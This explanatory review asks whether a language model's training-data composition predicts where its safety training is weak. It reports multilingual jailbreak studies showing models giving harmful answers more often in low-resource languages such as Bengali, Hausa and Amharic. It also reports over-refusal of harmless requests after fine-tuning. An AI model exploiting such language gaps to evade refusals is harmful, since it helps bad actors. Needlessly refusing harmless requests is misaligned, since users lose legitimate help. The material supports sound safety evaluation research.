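# Predicting Where Safety Training Is Weak from the Make-up of a Language Model's Training Data

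## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them also train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and most of that training is in standard English prose. Refusals are often less reliable when people write in other languages or in slang, dialect or technical jargon. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer a faithful translation of it.

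Could a developer predict where safety training will be weak from the model's training data alone? The obvious quantity to look at is the *data share*, the fraction of the training text that belongs to one language, one subject domain (such as medicine or law) or one register. A register is a variety of language used in a particular situation or by a particular group, such as formal prose, slang or a dialect. A developer can measure data share with little effort before the model exists, whereas testing refusals in hundreds of languages takes much more work and requires a trained model.

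### How developers build a language model

Training begins with *pretraining*. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, the corpus, mostly from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. In the basic version of this procedure, every token counts once, so a language with 0.1% of the tokens supplies 0.1% of the terms in the average. This is the simplest reason to expect data share to matter for anything a model does.

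The penalty is calculated the same way for harmful and harmless text. After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given and has no particular tendency to refuse.

Most companies don't publish their training data, so the clearest figures come from fully open models, whose developers release the data as well as the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family, from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter rounds of the same kind of training followed, the first on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, and the second on 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents.

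The model learns to behave like an assistant only after that. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates worked examples, each a prompt with a good answer. *Preference training* then uses better and worse answers. The common version takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a fully open Swiss model, describes training with a variant in which each answer has its own score. Olmo 3 adds a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes answers itself and a program or another model grades them.

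*Safety training* is the small part of these later stages that teaches a model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. For the Olmo 3 model that answers directly, without long written-out reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts for fine-tuning, of which 110,295, about 5%, came from sets they label as safety data. In preference training the figure was 26,671 out of 259,922, about 10%. Their reinforcement learning for this model used general chat, mathematics and code. All of this is tiny compared with pretraining. Even if every safety example in the fine-tuning set ran to a generous 1,000 tokens, together they would come to about one token for every 50,000 in the pretraining run.

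Safety data makes up an even smaller share of Apertus's fine-tuning examples. The sets with a safety or refusal label account for at most 1.4%, and the larger of the two also contains ordinary chat. But these counts miss some of the training that encourages safe answers, because examples without a safety label can also make a model more cautious. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran preference training on roughly 450,000 prompts, and for most of them the scores came from a separate model built to reward harmlessness along with correctness and helpfulness.

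### Why refusals can reach less far than ability

Pretraining data is broad as well as large. The Apertus corpus has text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not English. The later training stages cover 149 languages, which is unusually many but less than a tenth of the number in pretraining. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has a multilingual category of 99,987 prompts, but these come from a general chat collection, and the safety sets are a separate category. A model can therefore learn a language from web pages and train on general chat in it, with few or no examples of refusals in that language.

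Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this gap *mismatched generalization*. It arises when an input lies outside what the safety training covered but inside what pretraining covered, so the model is able to respond but its training to refuse does not carry over. They distinguished this from a different cause of failure, in which the goal of following instructions conflicts with the goal of refusing. They also warned that making models bigger would not close the gap and might widen it, since a bigger model learns more abilities from its corpus while the safety training stays the same.

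The definition has two halves, and both matter for anyone hoping to read safety off a table of data shares.

If a language is so rare in the corpus that the model cannot follow a request in it or write a usable reply, the answer will be harmless whether or not the model learned to refuse. Mismatched generalization therefore suggests, if anything, that the least safe languages are in the middle of the range, where there is enough text for the model to be competent but not enough safety training to match, rather than among those with the least data.

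The half of the definition about safety training is harder to specify, because training in one language can affect behaviour in another. Wei and colleagues noted that earlier work by developers had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages, and they urged caution about how far it does. A model's *safety coverage* is the range of languages, domains and registers in which the taught behaviour still holds. It can be much wider than the list of languages in the safety data, and how much wider has to be found by experiment. Neither half of the definition contains quantities, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a 0.5% share of the corpus is safe or dangerous.

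### The 2023 findings

The experiment that did most to tie the problem to quantities of data came from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They sorted languages by *resource level*, that is, by how much text exists in them. As a measure they took each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. Their bands have become common currency:

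- High-resource: over 1% of Common Crawl. Examples are Russian, German, Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese.
- Medium-resource: 0.1% to 1%. Examples are Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek and Hindi.
- Low-resource: under 0.1%. Examples are Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Swahili and Javanese.

Deng and colleagues took the cut-offs between bands, 1% and 0.1%, from earlier work on ability rather than from safety results, so the cut-offs alone are no reason to expect safety to change at those points. The bands also describe the web, and the shares in ChatGPT's training corpus, which OpenAI has not published, may be quite different.

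In a preliminary test, the team took 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, machine-translated them into 30 languages, ten per band, and gave them to the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompts were written to get past safety training. The *unsafe-answer rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from about 11% in the high band to 55% in the low band, based on 150 answers per band. This result made people ask whether data could predict safety.

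They then ran a larger test with 315 prompts, which native speakers translated into nine languages. The rates were much lower, since most of these prompts were less contrived, but the band averages stayed in the same order. The averages for high-, medium- and low-resource languages were 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9% for ChatGPT, and 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2% for GPT-4. In both models, the rate for low-resource languages was about three times the rate for high-resource ones. Individual languages followed this order less closely.

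| Language | Band | ChatGPT, unsafe answers (%) | GPT-4, unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Chinese | high | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Italian | high | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | medium | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Korean | medium | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| Thai | medium | 18.1 | 5.1 |
| Bengali | low | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Swahili | low | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Javanese | low | 8.6 | 11.4 |

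With ChatGPT, Swahili and Vietnamese have the same rate, 25 unsafe answers out of 315, although they are at opposite ends of the resource scale. Thai's rate is more than twice as high. The low band's average is high because of Bengali; the other two languages in the band average 8.3%, which is lower than the medium band's average. With GPT-4, however, all three low-resource languages have higher rates than all the others, while the high and medium bands are hard to tell apart. Three languages per band are too few to show whether safety declines steadily from the high band to the low, as the ChatGPT averages might suggest, or drops suddenly in the low band, as the GPT-4 averages might suggest.

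A correlation between scarce web text and weak safety also can't show the cause, because languages with little web text tend to have few safety examples as well. Deng and colleagues' explanation was that models get their multilingual ability in pretraining and that safety training then fails to regulate it, which would mean the weak languages lack safety data. The team also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, and it gave unsafe answers to only 4.4% of the Thai prompts. But its developers had added Thai to both pretraining and fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show which shortage is responsible either.

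*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 finding that harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and under 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

All these figures come from models that are now several generations old, and later models behave differently. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) found in *How I Aligned Your Model* that some recent open models stay near zero after translation, others get worse, and Llama-3.3-70B is at its most vulnerable in English.

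### Three claims that can come apart

The claim that training data predicts weak safety may mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The *association claim* is that languages, domains and registers with a smaller data share have higher unsafe-answer rates on average. It can be true even if scarce pretraining text has no effect by itself and only tends to occur alongside scarce safety data. The 2023 results are evidence for this claim for languages in that year's models, but they don't cover domains or registers.

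The *threshold claim* is that safety drops abruptly rather than proportionally once a language's share of the training data falls below some point. If such a point exists and a developer can locate it, the developer can aim to get every supported language above it. If safety instead declines gradually as the share shrinks, no share is special and each bit of extra data adds a bit of safety.

The *forecasting claim* is the most demanding. It holds that the composition of the data predicts weak spots well enough to act on, for example by deciding before release which languages need testing or more safety examples. The forecast has to work on languages or models that were not used to build it. It would be very useful because a model can be trained on far more languages than its developers test for safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues pretrained Apertus on 1,811 languages and ran their multilingual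 safety benchmark in 12.

None of these depends on the others. Safety could rise smoothly with a language's share of the training data, with no threshold, and the shares could still give excellent forecasts. A threshold could exist but fall at a different share in every model, so finding it in one would help little with the next. Forecasting could even work if safety did not rise steadily with share. Suppose languages in the middle of the range were reliably the least safe, because the model cannot write a harmful answer at all in the rarest ones. A developer could still predict from the shares which languages would be weak.

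Safety can be weaker in languages with less training data even when there is no threshold at which it drops sharply and a language's share of the data doesn't reliably predict whether it needs extra safety work. In an invented case, a developer tests a model in forty languages. The average unsafe-answer rate is 8% for languages with about 1% of the training data, 10% for those with 0.1%, 12% for those with 0.01%, and 14% for those with 0.001%, with intermediate shares falling in between. Each tenfold drop in data adds the same two points, so there is no share at which safety suddenly gets worse. Individual languages also vary by up to seven points on either side of these averages, for reasons that the shares do not capture. The developer does extra safety work on any language above 10%. Rates range from 3% to 15% among languages with 1% of the data, and from 7% to 21% among those with 0.001%.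 Every group has languages on both sides of the limit, so the developer still has to test all forty.

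## How much data a language, domain or register has

Each of the forty languages in that invented case had a single share of the data, but for a real language, people use several different numbers as its share or amount of data, and these can differ greatly.

A training run with published figures shows how far. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models on MADLAD-400, a corpus of Common Crawl text in more than 400 languages. For their most multilingual models they did not draw text in proportion to how much of it the corpus contains. English got 5% of the training tokens, fifty other languages got 1.42% each, and the rest got less. In a run of one trillion tokens, that works out as follows for four of the languages:

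| Language | Unique tokens in the corpus | Share of the training mix | Tokens the model sees | Passes through the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 5% | 50 billion | 0.02 |
| French | 363 billion | 1.42% | 14.2 billion | 0.04 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 1.42% | 14.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.72% | 7.2 billion | 9.3 |

French and Hindi have the same share of the training mix, but the model trains on no French text more than once, while it goes through the whole Hindi collection almost twice. The corpus has about 3,600 times as much English as Swahili, yet English has only seven times Swahili's share of the mix.

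A share also doesn't determine the number of tokens, because that depends on the length of the run. One percent of a 100-billion-token run is 1 billion tokens, and one percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion is 59 billion. If a developer quadruples the number of languages in a model and divides the tokens evenly, each language's share falls by 75%. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the developer can keep the loss (the average prediction penalty) the same by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which leaves each language with only 32% fewer tokens than before. Comparing only the shares would therefore exaggerate the effect on each language.

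The amount of text in a token also varies between languages. If a model splits the words of one language into twice as many pieces as those of another, the same text takes twice as many tokens in that language. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the number of tokens for the same text differs by more than 15 times between some pairs of languages.

### Effective data

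Training a model on the same billion tokens four times teaches it more than training on them once, but less than training on four billion different tokens. Spanish text also teaches it something about Portuguese. A language's *effective data* is the amount of text the model trains on in that language, with a discount for repetition and an addition for what the model learns from other languages.

Longpre and colleagues built their scaling law, also called ATLAS, around this number. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. They fitted theirs to results from 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). It has three terms:

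loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that remains however large the model or its data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. N is the number of parameters and D is the effective data. A, B, α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fit to the runs, so the second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the effective data grows.

The effective data is itself a sum:

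D = S(target language) + τ₁ S(language 1) + τ₂ S(language 2) + τ₃ S(language 3) + τ S(all other languages)

Each τ is a transfer weight, which sets how much a token of another language is worth to the target language. Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in their mixes, and grouped the rest together.

S is the saturation function, which handles repetition. Suppose a language has U unique tokens and the model sees T tokens of it in training. Up to one full pass, every token counts in full, so S = T. After that,

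S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) / λ]

The fitted number λ sets how fast repeated text loses its value. S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however many passes the model makes.

Suppose a language has 1 billion unique tokens that the model sees four times, and let λ be 0.5 for illustration. The exponent is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.223. S is then 1 + 0.777/0.5, or about 2.55 billion tokens. The model has processed 4 billion tokens, and further repetition could not raise S above 3 billion. Suppose the mix also contains 50 billion fresh tokens of a related language with a transfer weight of 0.05. They add 2.5 billion, for a total of about 5.05 billion. A second language with the same share and the same amount of unique text, but no such relative, stays at 2.55 billion, about half as much effective data.

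The effect of a twofold difference on the loss depends on β. In the laws that Longpre and colleagues fitted to single languages, β was 0.41 for English and 0.26 for Swahili, so doubling the effective data cuts the third term by about a quarter for English and a sixth for Swahili.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested the discount for repetition in over 2,000 runs. They mixed a limited amount of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other scarce text with plentiful general text. Earlier work on single sources had led to a rule of thumb that more than about four passes is wasteful. In mixtures, the best number of passes rose to 15 or 20, because the general text kept supplying something new. Beyond some number of passes, though, the loss on the scarce text went up again as the models memorised it, which a function that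 only levels off cannot reproduce. The turning point depended on the number of passes and not on the share, so a share that was harmless with a large German collection did damage with a small one. A law that treated repeated tokens as new also extrapolated worse on the German runs. Its *R²* was 0.78, against 0.95 for their own law. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.)

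Accounting for the help from other languages matters most when the mix is new. Longpre and colleagues fitted ATLAS to runs with one language, two languages or the full 400-language mix, and tested it on other mixes. When they counted only the target language's own tokens, R² was 0.64. Adding all other tokens as a single total raised it only to 0.66, while giving three languages their own weights raised it to 0.82. The pattern was different for predicting the loss of the largest models, where adding the single total was enough to raise R² from −0.75 to 0.89. So to forecast an untried mix, a developer needs to know which other languages are in it and how much text they add, neither of which can be read from the language's own share.

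To find out which languages help each other, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. The transfer score is zero if the two-language model needs exactly twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, because it has then seen just as much of the target language. The score is positive if the model needs fewer tokens than that and negative if it needs more. The researchers measured fewer than a hundred pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from runs that used less compute.

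Sharing a script or a language family improved the score, but the average was negative even for pairs with the same script, at −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. A score of −0.23 means that the two-language model needed 2.23 times as many tokens instead of twice as many. Relatedness therefore mostly reduced interference, and a language commonly helped another only when the two were close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every partner. Two languages did not generally affect each other equally, and interference shrank in larger models. The weight of 0.05 in the worked example is therefore favourable, and Urdu might get no benefit from its neighbours.

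ATLAS did less well when other researchers tested it. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024), in an updated version of *M³ Scaling Law*, fitted it to runs that combined English with Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili. Its average R² on held-out runs was 0.35, against 0.67 for their own law. Many of these runs had two stages, with more of the target language in the second, and ATLAS has no term for the order of the data. This explains at most part of the gap, because ATLAS also had a lower R² on single-stage runs, 0.43 against 0.72.

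The order of the training data mattered a good deal. According to the formula that Akimoto and colleagues fitted to their Japanese runs, a model trained on one-eighth Japanese throughout has a loss about 24% higher than a model trained for just as long on fresh Japanese alone. If the average is still one-eighth but the last stage is half Japanese, the gap is about 14%. Developers do change the mix late in training, as with the extra mathematics and code in Olmo 3, so even an accurate figure for a language's or domain's share of the whole run can be misleading.

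All of these laws predict how well a model predicts ordinary text. They help predict whether a model is competent in a language, which is the first half of mismatched generalization, but they don't cover refusals. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea of effective data to fine-tuning, where much of the safety training happens, but they too modelled the loss rather than refusals.

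### Data-mixing laws

ATLAS starts from amounts. A data-mixing law starts from the list of proportions and predicts the loss on each part of the mix, for a given model size and length of run. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, introduced the name. They first trained small models on five mixes of computer code from GitHub and general web pages, with between 25% and 75% code. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, its logarithm fell in a straight line as the proportion rose. For several sources, the law becomes

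loss on source i = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + …)

where each r is the proportion of one source and each t is a fitted number for how much that source lowers or raises the loss on source i. With three sources, Ye and colleagues fitted the law to 24 mixes and tested it on eight others. The average error for code was about 0.04, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. They also used the law to choose a mix for a model with a billion parameters, which did as well as a model trained 48% longer on the standard mix.

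They chose an exponential over the more usual power law because a power law gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, whereas real losses stay modest there because a model learns something about every source from the others. The choice matters for rare languages, because the two formulas can fit equally well between 25% and 75% and still predict different losses at the much smaller shares these languages have. If a language's share drops from 1% to 0.1%, an exponential law with a slope of −3, for example, predicts that the reducible part of the loss will rise by less than 3%. The power law that Akimoto and colleagues fitted to the share of Japanese predicts that the whole loss will rise by about a quarter, if the law holds at such small shares. Both formulas are also smooth, so neither could represent abrupt learning at a critical mixing ratio, if it occurs.

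*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) gives a more recent explanation of the curves. It assumes that text requires many small skills, some common and some rare, and that a model can learn only a limited number of them. Sources such as GitHub, books and Wikipedia share the common skills, like basic grammar, but differ in the rare ones, which compete for the model's remaining capacity. Raising one source's proportion makes its rare skills more valuable to learn, and they displace those of other sources. The loss on a source can therefore change even when its own data does not. Dai and Zheng's law fitted the measured losses better than earlier laws, with fewer free parameters, and it predicted good mixes for models larger than those used to fit it.

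That last result matters because developers want to try mixes on small models and use the answer on a large one. *RegMix* trained 512 models with a million parameters each to choose a mix for a model a thousand times larger. This method assumes that the best mix at small scale is also the best at large scale, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). Two other papers give good reasons to doubt this. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) argues that if models learn some sources faster than others, any fixed mix becomes suboptimal as the run gets longer. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a full run can repeat data that a short trial doesn't. If a source has 1 billion tokens and a 1% share of the mix, a 10-billion-token trial uses a tenth of it, while a trillion-token run goes through it ten times, so the trial can't show the effect of that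 repetition.

Practical results are also mixed. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), it also found that no method it compared consistently beat equal proportions. If loss forecasts are this unreliable when developers know every proportion exactly, outsiders who have to guess the proportions will probably do worse.

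### Stand-ins for an unpublished mix

People outside the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have to guess how much of the training data is in a given language, domain or register. Most safety studies that sort languages by resource level use Common Crawl, as Deng and colleagues did.

Common Crawl publishes its statistics as page counts, and pages vary greatly in length. The program that labels the pages by language recognises 160 languages, according to a Common Crawl note reproduced by Greenstone. Apertus's corpus has more than ten times as many. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

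These faults matter less than what developers do afterwards. Common Crawl is a fair guide to how much text a developer can easily find in a language, but the developer decides how much of it to train on. Longpre and colleagues note that about 8% of the tokens in Meta's Llama 3 were not English, while in Apertus the figure is about 40%. In the mix that Longpre and colleagues used, Tamil had the same share as German, although Deng and colleagues put Tamil in their lowest band and German in their highest.

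*Tokenizer fertility* is the average number of tokens per word. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns from sample text which strings of letters are frequent enough to get their own token. It splits words from languages that are rare in the sample into more pieces, so high fertility suggests little data. Lundin and colleagues compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy was lower where fertility was higher in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. For Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points, but for DeepSeek R1 on general facts there was almost no relationship.

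As Lundin and colleagues point out, fertility and the amount of training data are correlated, so their results can't separate the two. Fertility also depends on grammar, because languages that build long words out of many parts need more tokens per word however much data there is. It also depends on the text used to train the tokenizer, which may not match the model's training mix. Longpre and colleagues used the same tokenizer for models trained only on Swahili and for models trained on 0.72% Swahili, so estimating Swahili's share from fertility would give the same answer for both. Fertility can't be measured for some closed models, and Lundin and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o1 out of the comparison because its tokenizer is not public.

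The remaining stand-in for the amount of data is the model's ability, such as its score on questions in the language. Later training can change ability without any change in the pretraining data. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same pretrained model, but on the African-language questions R1 averaged 67.1% and V3 54.0%. Scores near the level of guessing also don't show whether a language has a little data or none. Aya 23, for example, averaged 23.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

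Ability is the worst of these measures for recovering the share of training data, but it may still be the most useful for questions about safety, because mismatched generalization depends on the model's competence. However, ability can only be measured once the model has been trained.

### What developers disclose

European law now requires companies to fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. One part of the form covers the kinds of data (text, images and so on), the overall size of the training data and its other characteristics. A January 2025 draft by the AI Office (2025), the Commission's body for AI, had blank lines for describing the data's "linguistic, regional, demographic and other relevant characteristics". *AI transparency a legal turning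 point*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, lists linguistic and demographic characteristics in the released template too, along with an estimated size for each kind of data.

A description in words gives a forecaster far too little detail. A company could truthfully write that its data is mainly English with substantial text in a hundred other languages, and readers still couldn't tell whether Thai makes up 1% or 0.01% of the data.

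The training data of Olmo 3 and Apertus is public, so anyone can count how much of it is in each language, domain or register. Developers can also publish useful figures without releasing the corpus. Longpre and colleagues printed the sampling rates of more than 400 languages on a single page. If that page also gave the number of unique tokens per language and the length of the training run, readers could calculate how many times the model saw each language's text.

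### Why domains and registers are harder to count

The amount of data in a language is easy to measure, because most pages are mainly in one language and a program can usually identify it. Subjects have no such natural boundaries. Research on data mixing mostly uses "domain" to mean a text's source. Medical text appears in encyclopedias, research papers, news and patients' forums, so the proportion of Wikipedia or scientific papers in a mix doesn't show how much of the mix is medical.

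To measure how much text a subject has, a developer needs a classifier that scores each document and a cut-off for which documents to include. The count can depend heavily on the cut-off. In an experiment by Sedova and colleagues with a filter for high-quality text, the top 1% of documents by score contained 26 million tokens, while the top 20% contained 982 million, nearly 38 times as many. Looser cut-offs also worked better in long training runs. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.33 for models that used documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 2.80 for models that repeated the top 1%. A filter for medicine or law would also need a cut-off, and no single choice would give the correct count.

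Registers are even harder to measure. One forum thread can move from formal prose to slang and back within a few lines, and a dialect may differ from the standard language in only a few words per sentence. A grammatical form such as the past tense occurs in almost every document, so counting documents doesn't show how much data it has. Even a variety that looks easy to identify can have a very low count. Longpre and colleagues list Russian in Latin letters, a spelling found mostly in informal messages, separately from Russian in Cyrillic. At their sampling rates, a run of one trillion tokens would include about 70,000 tokens of Russian in Latin letters and 14.2 billion in Cyrillic. The web may have that little Russian in Latin letters, or the language detector may have missed most of it, and the sampling rate doesn't show which.

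The amount of text in a register would be a poor measure of its effective data. Much of what a model learns from other English text also applies to English slang, so transfer probably adds far more to slang's effective data than the slang text itself does. Estimating this would require transfer weights between registers. ATLAS has weights for languages and the mixing laws have them for sources, but neither has them for registers.

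## What counts as weaker safety

Predicting weak safety from training data requires a way to measure safety, usually the rate of unsafe answers. This rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of harmless answers, so a model that refuses in fluent Swahili and a model that replies with nonsense both score zero, although only the first shows any effect of safety training.

### Harmful answers, refusals and neither

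Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, sorted answers into three groups. An answer is *jailbroken* if it does in substance what the harmful request asked and *refused* if it explicitly declines. It is *deflected* if it does neither, typically because it is off the subject or the model apparently did not understand. The researchers put harmful requests to 16 models in English and in African languages, with no added attack to get past refusals. The averages were as follows:

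| | Harmful answer (%) | Refusal (%) | Deflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8 | 78.1 | 6.1 |
| Six African languages | 17.2 | 62.7 | 20.1 |

Models refused about 15 points less often in African languages than in English, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points because deflections made up nearly all of the difference. The drop in safety is therefore clear when measured by refusals but slight when measured by unsafe answers. Some models differed a lot from the average. Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe-answer rate rose from 13.9% to 32.6%, while Grok-4's fell from 23.1% to 9.0%, and Grok-4 refused slightly more often than in English.

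An AI model, GPT-4.1, assigned those labels. For a smaller set of 50 requests and five models, three native speakers of each language labelled the answers, and the majority decided:

| Language | Harmful answer (%) | Refusal (%) | Deflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Hausa | 47.6 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| Chichewa | 41.6 | 36.4 | 22.0 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Yorùbá | 34.4 | 26.8 | 38.8 |
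| Amharic | 21.6 | 15.2 | 63.2 |

Amharic has the lowest unsafe-answer rate of the six languages and also the lowest refusal rate. Swahili, which has the most resources, has by far the most refusals but only the third-lowest unsafe-answer rate. Two researchers with the same answers and data shares could therefore disagree about whether more data goes with more safety, depending on which rate they use.

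Akinode and colleagues recommend combining harmful answers and deflections into one failure rate. That is sensible for judging whether the taught behaviour still works in a language. But the combined rate also counts rambling, useless replies to dangerous requests as failures, so the unsafe-answer rate is better for judging how much harm a model could do today.

Deflections also matter for forecasting because they may not last. Grok-3 deflected about 50% of the Amharic versions of requests written for African settings, and Grok-4.3 deflected about 27%. Refusals rose between the two models, but so did harmful answers, from 13.1% to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that deflections can turn into harmful answers when a model understands more. Mismatched generalization implies that extra training data in a rare language could have the same effect.

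A model can deflect a request it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, a language it understands. Harmless requests give a rough way to separate such deflections from those caused by incomprehension, and the increase over the English rate is a better guide to incomprehension than the raw rate. DeepSeek-3.2 deflected 11% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in English, 16% in Swahili and 47% in Amharic.

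Judging errors and the choice of requests also affect any comparison between languages. As a judge, GPT-4.1 chose the same label as native speakers for 80% of Swahili answers, but for only 57% of Amharic and 58% of Igbo answers, and two newer AI judges did only a little better on average. With that many errors, a gap of a few points between two languages may come from the judge. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of a standard set of requests in English and 9% in Swahili. When the researchers adapted the same requests to African settings, the rates were 23% and 24%. The choice of requests made more difference than the language, so rates from different sets aren't comparable.

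### Models that look safe because they are weak

The clearest case of false safety comes from Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful Hausa requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, before training it further. An AI judge found every answer safe, so the model had a "refusal rate" of 100%, which the researchers calculated as the share of answers that were not harmful. The same judge rated the Hausa as low quality in 96.2% of the answers and high quality in 0.4%. When the researchers read examples, they found that the model often failed to engage with the request.

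Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same model and got a very different figure, counting only answers that a judge recognised as refusals. The model refused 85.6% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 28.8% in six low-resource ones. Hausa was not among the six and the requests were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The different definitions alone could also produce a gap like this. If a model refuses 29 requests out of 100 and gives harmless, rambling replies to the other 71, its refusal rate is 100% by the first definition and 29% by the second.

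Lemofouet and colleagues went on to train four new versions of the model on Hausa safety examples. All four also scored 100%, so the refusal rate could not show whether the training had done anything. Other measures changed a great deal:

| Version | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless requests (0 to 1) | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
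| Fine-tuned on 3,000 corrected translations | 40.5 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on those and 7,000 uncorrected ones | 24.5 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| The 3,000-example version after preference training | 11.0 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| The 10,000-example version after preference training | 11.0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's refusals but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. Preference training removed most of the unnecessary refusals, but the quality of the Hausa fell back to its starting level. An AI judge, Google's Gemini, gave all these scores. In Akinode and colleagues' comparison, a Gemini judge agreed with Hausa speakers on about three answers in four, so the large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the small ones.

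The same problem appears on a larger scale in a study of small models. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, put 70 harmful questions to 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters, in seven languages. All 59 had a lower unsafe-answer rate in Swahili than in English. TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat-v1.0 gave harmful answers to 71% of the questions in English, 6% in Swahili and none in Bengali. Its developers list English as its only supported language, and it probably can't write a useful answer in Bengali, harmful or otherwise. The lack of harmful answers in Bengali therefore doesn't show that its safety training works best in that language.

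Some studies leave out unusable answers, which creates a different problem. Suppose a model gets 1,000 harmful requests, refuses 510, gives harmful answers to 90 and produces gibberish for the other 400. The unsafe-answer rate is 9% of all answers but 15% of the readable ones. The second figure better describes the model's behaviour when it can respond coherently, but the readable answers are not a random sample, since the model may respond best to requests that are short or use common words. Neuwinger and colleagues warn of this problem in their own results. Apertus-70B, the larger of the Swiss models, repeats itself endlessly on most Amharic requests, so its unsafe-answer rate of 9.0% in Amharic reflects only a minority of its answers and may not be comparable with its 19.5% in Albanian.

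Some tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) make the model pick one of two given answers. This avoids unreadable replies, but a model that can't follow the question at all still scores about 50%.

### What safety training costs on harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an unsafe-answer rate of zero, so a measure of safety also has to count refusals of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues use *refusal selectivity*, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. On average, their three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In low-resource languages they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests, which gives a selectivity of about 34 points.

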